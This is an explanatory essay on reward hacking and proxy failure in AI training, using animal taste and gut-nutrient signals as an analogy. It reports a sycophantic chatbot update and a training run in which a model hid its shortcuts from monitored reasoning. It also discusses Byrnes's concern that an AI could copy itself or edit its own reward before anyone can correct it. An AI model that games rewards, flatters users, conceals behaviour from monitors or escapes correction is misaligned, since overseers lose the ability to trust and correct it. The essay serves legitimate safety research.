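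The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured their responses, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had already pushed the model to earn such ratings, so good results were weak evidence that it was better. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

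### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

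Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and was not part of any model Google released. It also reports that features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because the features are only an indirect sign of shortcuts.

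In a similar run that did not expose the reasoning to the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although it comes from one comparison.

Penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut can teach a policy to hide the shortcut rather than give it up. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average because it sometimes fails, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.8. A shortcut the policy mentions then earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, so the penalty seems to work. But a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 1, and training will favour that if the policy ever tries it.

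At the end of the run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained of some use. But a developer who counted only these mentions would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour probably got worse. Google cites the run to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A check is most likely to lose its value in training when the policy can change the measurement more easily than the thing it measures. For example, leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning takes no effort, and flattering a user is easier than solving a hard problem. It is much harder to score well on a mathematics problem without finding the correct answer if the policy can't see or alter the answer key. This helps explain why Hong and colleagues could use such answers in training without the collapse they saw with a fixed reward model.

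Developers still have to use some outcomes in training, because a reward model can't learn from evidence they withhold, but they can reserve other evidence for testing. The reserved evidence should measure something different from the training evidence. If the reward model learns from customer ratings, for example, the test could measure whether customers return what they bought. Setting aside a fifth of the ratings would not be enough, since a policy that has learned to earn high ratings will do well on those too. Even with a different measure, a developer who keeps changing the training until the test results look good gradually turns the test into another target.

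### Borrowing regulation from the body

Some researchers want to give AI systems an equivalent of bodily needs. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a design based on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. An artificial agent would monitor variables such as its energy supply, temperature, mechanical strain and uncertainty, and try to keep each within a preferred range. Its reward would be

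reward = task reward − λ × internal cost,

where the internal cost grows as the variables leave their ranges and λ sets how much that matters.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtracting a penalty does not guarantee that on its own. Suppose one action has a task reward of 10 and an internal penalty of 3, and a safer action has a reward of 5 and no penalty. If λ is 1, the first action scores 7 and the agent chooses it. If λ is 2, it scores 4 and the agent chooses the safer one. But if an error in the reward model raises the first action's task reward to 100, the agent will choose it at either setting. A firm limit on the internal variables would stop the agent from accepting severe instability in exchange for a high reward, but it would not help when the overrated action puts no strain on the agent.

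The larger problem is that these variables measure the agent's condition, not whether it did what the developer wanted. A robot can have a full battery and cool motors while it hides rubbish under a carpet instead of cleaning the floor. The homeostatic models of animals had a similar limit, because recomputing reward from the animal's needs did not correct a wrong estimate of what a food supplies.

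Part of the proposal could make a wrong reward more harmful. The agent's internal state would control how strictly it picks the action with the highest estimated value. In what Candia-Rivera calls conservative regulation, an agent in poor condition experiments less. Suppose it values one action at 2 and another at 1. With the formula's "temperature" setting at 1, it picks the first action 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises that to 98%. If the first action's higher value comes from an error in the reward, an agent in poor condition will make the mistake more often, much as a hungrier animal acts more eagerly on a false sign of food.

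Candia-Rivera's review sets four measurable requirements for such agents: tracking their internal state, keeping it within bounds, adjusting their behaviour to uncertainty, and changing their subgoals when their internal state drifts. It does not require them to resist reward hacking. The uncertainty signal is the most promising part for that purpose, because an agent could ask for a human check when an output is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Researchers could test this by training the same policy against a flawed reward model with and without the signal, then measuring the quality of each version's work with evidence that neither had trained on.

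## Does the biological case support a design rule for AI?

The research on animals suggests that AI systems should pair a fast learned reward with a slower check that measures the target more directly. The argument for this design rule has four premises.

1. Nutrient signals correct the value of misleading tastes.
2. They can do so because they are causally closer to nutrition than taste is, make different errors, arrive later with the power to revise a taste's value, and are partly signals that animals do not seek for their own sake.
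3. Developers can give learned rewards checks with these properties.
4. The checks keep working when training optimises a capable policy against them.

The animal experiments support the argument's claims about the gut fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence about AI, especially about whether a check would keep working under optimisation.

### How far the gut corrects taste

Mice still choose sweetener over water, and people in a month-long trial continued to value a sucralose drink. If nutrient signals leave that much of the error uncorrected, they may seem a poor model for fixing a reward.

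Mice choose sugar over artificial sweetener once they can compare the two, and much of AI training also works by comparison. If a fabricated answer and a sound one both score 8, a check that takes 3 points off the fabricated one makes training favour the sound one. But if the model never produces a sound answer, the fabricated one may still outscore the alternatives despite the penalty. Developers can avoid this by letting a failed check cancel the whole score, whereas the gut apparently cannot cancel an innate liking for sweetness.

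### What makes a check useful

Animals provide examples of what happens when a feature of the system is missing. These examples can help show which features matter, which we can't learn just by listing the features of one working system. Each example also suggests something a developer could measure.

| Condition for a useful check | Where animals lack it | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|---|
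| It is causally closer to the target | MDG activates the gut's sugar signal without supplying energy | Whether outputs that pass the check hold up under thorough examination |
| Its errors differ from the proxy's | Sucralose also activates part of the sweet receptor in the gut | How often the check and the reward model overrate the same output |
| It can change the proxy's value | Innate sweet liking seems to survive missing nutrients | Whether a failed check can cancel a high score |
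| Triggering it brings no reward in itself | Animals work for direct stimulation of some vagal neurons | Whether the policy can pass the check without doing better work |

A late check is useful when it draws on consequences that had not happened earlier. An equally informative immediate check would be better, so lateness is not an advantage in itself and is not in the table.

The psychologist Bruce Burns suggests a further condition in a commentary on John and colleagues. People often answer a hard question by substituting an easier one. With the availability heuristic, for example, they judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This heuristic relies on a proxy, but Burns argues that feedback does not make heuristics fail the way it made the bounty on rat tails fail. He thinks this may be because the regulator and the agent have the same goal when a heuristic works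 well. No part of a person's memory is rewarded for making crime seem common, whereas a newspaper that profits from vivid crime stories is, and its readers may come to overestimate crime.

Gut cells, like memory, depend on the body they inform. If a mouse's gut cells often signalled sugar when there was none, the mouse would eat badly and the cells would be poorly nourished too. A policy in training doesn't depend in this way on doing what the developer wants, because training strengthens whatever raises its score. A check modelled on the gut would therefore lack part of what keeps the gut reliable. Even in animals this protection is incomplete, as addictive drugs show.

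### No sensor for intent

Mice evolved a protein that carries glucose, a single kind of molecule. There is no comparable instrument for detecting what a developer intended, and the developer may not have intended anything in particular for a case that nobody foresaw.

For many tasks, though, developers can measure part of what they want. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes a common situation in reinforcement learning where the true measure of success is available but sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that always scores 0 has nothing to learn from, so designers usually write a substitute reward that gives more frequent feedback, and adjust it by trial and error. For example, a robot learning to carry a glass of water to a table might earn a point for every metre it covers. The developer can still check after each attempt whether the glass arrived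 full. The points correspond to sweetness, and the full glass corresponds to the nutrient signal.

Other targets have no such measure. Browning and Veit (2024) describe the effect on their own field in *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure*. Early researchers wanted other scientists to take them seriously, so they chose indicators they could measure objectively, such as heart rate and stress hormones. The field then concentrated on reducing stress and long neglected whether animals had good experiences. Browning and Veit recommend a few carefully chosen proxies that cover different aspects of welfare, and expect this to bring stability.

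Their advice makes sense for AI too, since a poor answer is less likely to satisfy several different measures than just one. But they do not test this advice, and farm and zoo managers probably search for loopholes much less thoroughly than a training algorithm does.

Developers could also have the system infer their intent from the reward they wrote. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a method that treats a written reward as possibly mistaken evidence about the true one, so that the system can work out when to trust it. Suppose a designer rewards a delivery robot for taking short routes, having tested it only on dry streets. When the robot reaches a flooded street, it could recognise that the designer's preference for short routes is weak evidence of what the designer wants in a flood, and ask for help. This makes the system more cautious where the proxy is uncertain, but someone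 still has to supply the missing information.

### Training searches for what fools the check

A mouse eats the food it finds and does not invent molecules that trigger its gut's reward signals without providing nutrition. AI training, by contrast, produces huge numbers of outputs and reinforces whichever ones score well. John and colleagues argue that even random change tends to weaken the link between a proxy and its goal, because the proxy reflects only a limited set of past environments, and that optimising the proxy weakens the link further.

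A check on a reward model can pass a large test and still fail in training. Suppose one output in a million is bad but gets a high reward and passes the check. Someone who inspects a thousand outputs will probably never see one, but a training run that produces 10 million will contain about ten. If each update then raises the odds of such outputs by 10%, they will make up half of the policy's outputs after about 145 updates.

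Some signals seem hard to fake because the same cause produces both the signal and the target, but John and colleagues show that even these can mislead females choosing a mate. Biologists have long thought that the red and yellow pigments of many birds and fish are signals of this kind, which only a healthy male can display strongly. Yet some male fish make other pigments that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify the colour without extra pigment.

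Developers should be similarly cautious about calling a check unfakeable. Before relying on a check, they could train a policy to fool it and see how much effort that takes. An answer key that the policy can neither see nor change should do well in such a test, but a judge that reads only the finished answer probably won't.

### What an impossibility result rules out

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises a result from Skalse and colleagues (2022). For any environment and any true reward, nobody can create a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. "Non-trivial" excludes a proxy that gives everything the same score. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

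A small example shows why hackable proxies are so common. An AI agent has an hour to add features to a program, fix its bugs or sit idle. The true value of an hour is 1 if spent on features and 2 if spent on bug fixing. Proxy A gives 2 for features and 1 for bug fixing, while proxy B gives 1 for features and 1.5 for bug fixing.

| How the agent spends the hour | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
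| All on features | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Half on each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 36 minutes on bugs, the rest idle | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All on bugs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both proxies are hackable. Proxy B ranks an hour of features above 36 minutes of bug fixing, although the features are worth less. But an agent that maximises proxy B will spend the whole hour on bugs, the best choice available, while an agent that maximises proxy A will spend it on features and achieve half as much. The impossibility result does not distinguish between the two proxies, because it shows only that a harmful change exists, not that optimisation will lead to it or how much harm it will do.

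The result also depends on which policies are available. Here the agent can divide its hour in any way, so any proxy with a different ratio between the two values ranks some pair of policies wrongly. If the agent could only sit idle or split the hour evenly, both proxies would rank its options correctly. Restricting what a system can do may therefore make an imperfect reward safe, but it also makes the system less useful.

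A reward combined with a check is still a proxy, so the check is no guarantee. It can still help a great deal if it moves the reward from something like proxy A to something like proxy B.

### Repairs that invite new exploits

Fixing a proxy can start an arms race. John and colleagues call this the *proxy treadmill* and illustrate it with pregnancy in primates and horses. Early on, mothers used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a mimic of the hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers came to require higher levels, and embryos evolved to produce more, until they were making enormous amounts. Mutations also made the mimic last longer in the mother's blood.

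Retraining a reward model could start a similar race. If developers penalise long answers, the policy may produce confident ones instead, and if they then penalise confidence, it may produce flattering ones. John and colleagues expect this kind of race to make systems more complicated and unstable.

Repairs may still be worthwhile. John and colleagues also mention drug regulation. During the twentieth century, companies kept finding ways around the rules and governments kept changing them, but medicines became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. A developer who has to keep repairing a reward should therefore measure whether each new exploit does less harm than the last, or takes more training to find.

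A higher level of control can also limit failures at the levels below it. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*. Suppose a company wants profit, so it judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Staff can make more calls by hanging up sooner, which loses sales. If the loss is large enough, the company must change the measure or go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that faced no market pressure. The factory made millions of flimsy nails when officials rewarded the number of nails, and a single giant nail when they rewarded weight.

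AI companies also face a market, where a chatbot that gives useless answers will lose customers. But a higher level of selection corrects only the failures that reduce what it selects for. If flattering advice keeps people subscribing, the market will reward it even when it harms them.

### What checks the last check?

Every check on a reward signal is itself a proxy, so something else has to reveal its errors. Natural selection does this for an animal's nutrient sensors, since badly fed animals leave fewer descendants.

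Selection is slow and wasteful. In the simplest model, a gene that gives its carriers 1% more offspring takes about 460 generations to spread from 1% of a population to half, or more than 11,000 years for people at 25 years a generation. In another commentary on John and colleagues, George Ainslie cites a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations as a sign that evolution is correcting a vulnerability to drugs, but he says any such correction takes generations. Jonathan Bartlett adds in his commentary that selection can only remove bad proxies or favour good ones that already exist, so something else must create them.

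Natural selection corrects reward signals through deaths, which would be an unacceptable way to correct a medical AI. Developers can do better, because they can foresee a failure and change a check before it happens. But they have no equivalent of survival, an outcome that clever scoring cannot alter. Their chain of checks ends with people judging whether the system is doing what it should, and people can be wrong or easy to persuade. Regular independent audits help, especially if the auditors do not share the developer's incentives, but they do not make that judgement a direct measurement of the target.

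### Byrnes's case that the problem is unsolved

Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning system and a largely fixed steering system, thinks correction after a failure could come too late for some future AI. He is writing about "brain-like AGI", a type of AI not yet invented that would learn by methods similar to the brain's and could carry out projects as ambitious as founding a company. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that a negative reward can teach such a system not to repeat a plan, but only after it has carried the plan out once. If the plan was to copy itself to other computers or edit its own reward, the developers may by then be unable to correct it.

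*We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that no one knows what reward would make an AI system care about people. One difficulty is that a penalty for lying applies only to the lies people detect. Suppose a lie earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 4 if someone detects it. If people catch 30% of lies, lying earns −0.5 on average, so the penalty seems to work. But if they catch only 10% of one kind of lie, that kind earns +0.5 on average, and training will favour it.

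Byrnes expects this problem with any reward that depends only on what an AI visibly does or on the state of the world. The gut's sugar signal is of this type, so he looks instead to human social instincts. People can feel pride or guilt about things that no one else knows. He proposes that the brain's reward circuits respond partly to what a person is thinking. In his example, someone who sees a large spider and closes their eyes is still afraid, because believing that a spider is nearby triggers some of the same circuits as seeing one.

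An AI reward built this way might respond to a lie that nobody had detected, because the system would represent it as a lie. Designers would need a reliable way to read those representations, and training could teach the system to hide them. Similarly, when the Google training run accidentally penalised written reasoning, the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Byrnes says his account of social instincts still needs much more experimental evidence, so it is a research direction rather than a design.

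Byrnes's argument may apply only partly to today's language models. He says that aligning brain-like AGI is a different and much harder problem than aligning them. Language models first learn to imitate human text, and one commenter on his post argues that reinforcement then mostly selects among behaviours they have already learned. If so, a bad reward could do less damage. But the commenter thinks most of the questions about reward still apply, because reinforcement has a growing role in training. Developers already see reward hacking in language models, which supports this view.

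Another commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asked about existing research that infers rewards from human behaviour. Byrnes replied that the field he wants would include these methods, along with ideas such as rewarding curiosity. So they disagree more about how close any of the methods is to working than about which ones to study.

In a reply to *Reward Function Design*, a third commenter describes a type of reward and says they can prove that it ranks every policy in the same order as the designers' own utility. Such a reward would leave nothing to exploit, so it would prevent reward hacking and be consistent with the impossibility result. But the designers must first write down a utility that captures what they want, and the proof would not show that they had done so.

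### Optimising less

Developers can also accept that the reward is imperfect and stop training before its errors dominate. Karwowski and colleagues studied when this helps, using simulated tasks small enough to solve exactly, such as crossing a grid or choosing branches of a tree. They paired each true reward with a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies and optimised each proxy with more and more pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The fall was smaller for agents that gave most weight to near-term rewards. The 19.3% figure would probably differ for language models, but the experiments show that an imperfect proxy often does no harm even under strong optimisation.

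Their explanation is geometric, and the agent with an hour to spend illustrates it. Suppose the agent starts idle and training increases proxy A as steeply as possible. Proxy A values features twice as much as bug fixing, so the agent adds two minutes of features for every minute of bug fixing. When the hour is full, it spends 40 minutes on features and 20 on bugs, and the true value has risen from 0 to 1.33. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving time from bugs to features. Once it spends the whole hour on features, the proxy has reached 2 and the true value has fallen to 1.

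Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping method that provably avoids this fall. The method treats each reward as a direction in the space of possible policies. A step raises the true reward if it points less than 90 degrees away from the true reward's direction. In the example, the two rewards point about 37 degrees apart, and the step that takes time from bugs points about 72 degrees away from the proxy. A developer who knew only that the proxy was up to 37 degrees off would stop, because the step could be as much as 109 degrees away from the true reward.

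Stopping early keeps the true value from falling below 1.33, but it doesn't help the developer find a better policy. The agent could have reached 2 by fixing bugs for the whole hour. A check that revealed the value of bug fixing could turn proxy A into something like proxy B, and further training would then help.

Byrnes also thinks simply stopping training is too crude for brain-like AGI. Too much training on a flawed reward teaches the system to exploit the flaws, but too little leaves its goals dependent on the order of its early experiences and unclear in new situations. He thinks it may help to block only certain kinds of learning, though he has no full solution. People sometimes do something similar when they refuse to try an addictive drug because they know it would change what they want.

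Stopping training early works better when developers also check the policy's later outcomes. The safe stopping point depends on how far the proxy is from the true reward, and developers cannot measure that distance from the proxy's scores alone. If they underestimate it, they will train past the peak in true reward, and if they overestimate it, they will give up improvements they could safely have had. Measuring later outcomes on a sample of the policy's work would give them a better estimate.
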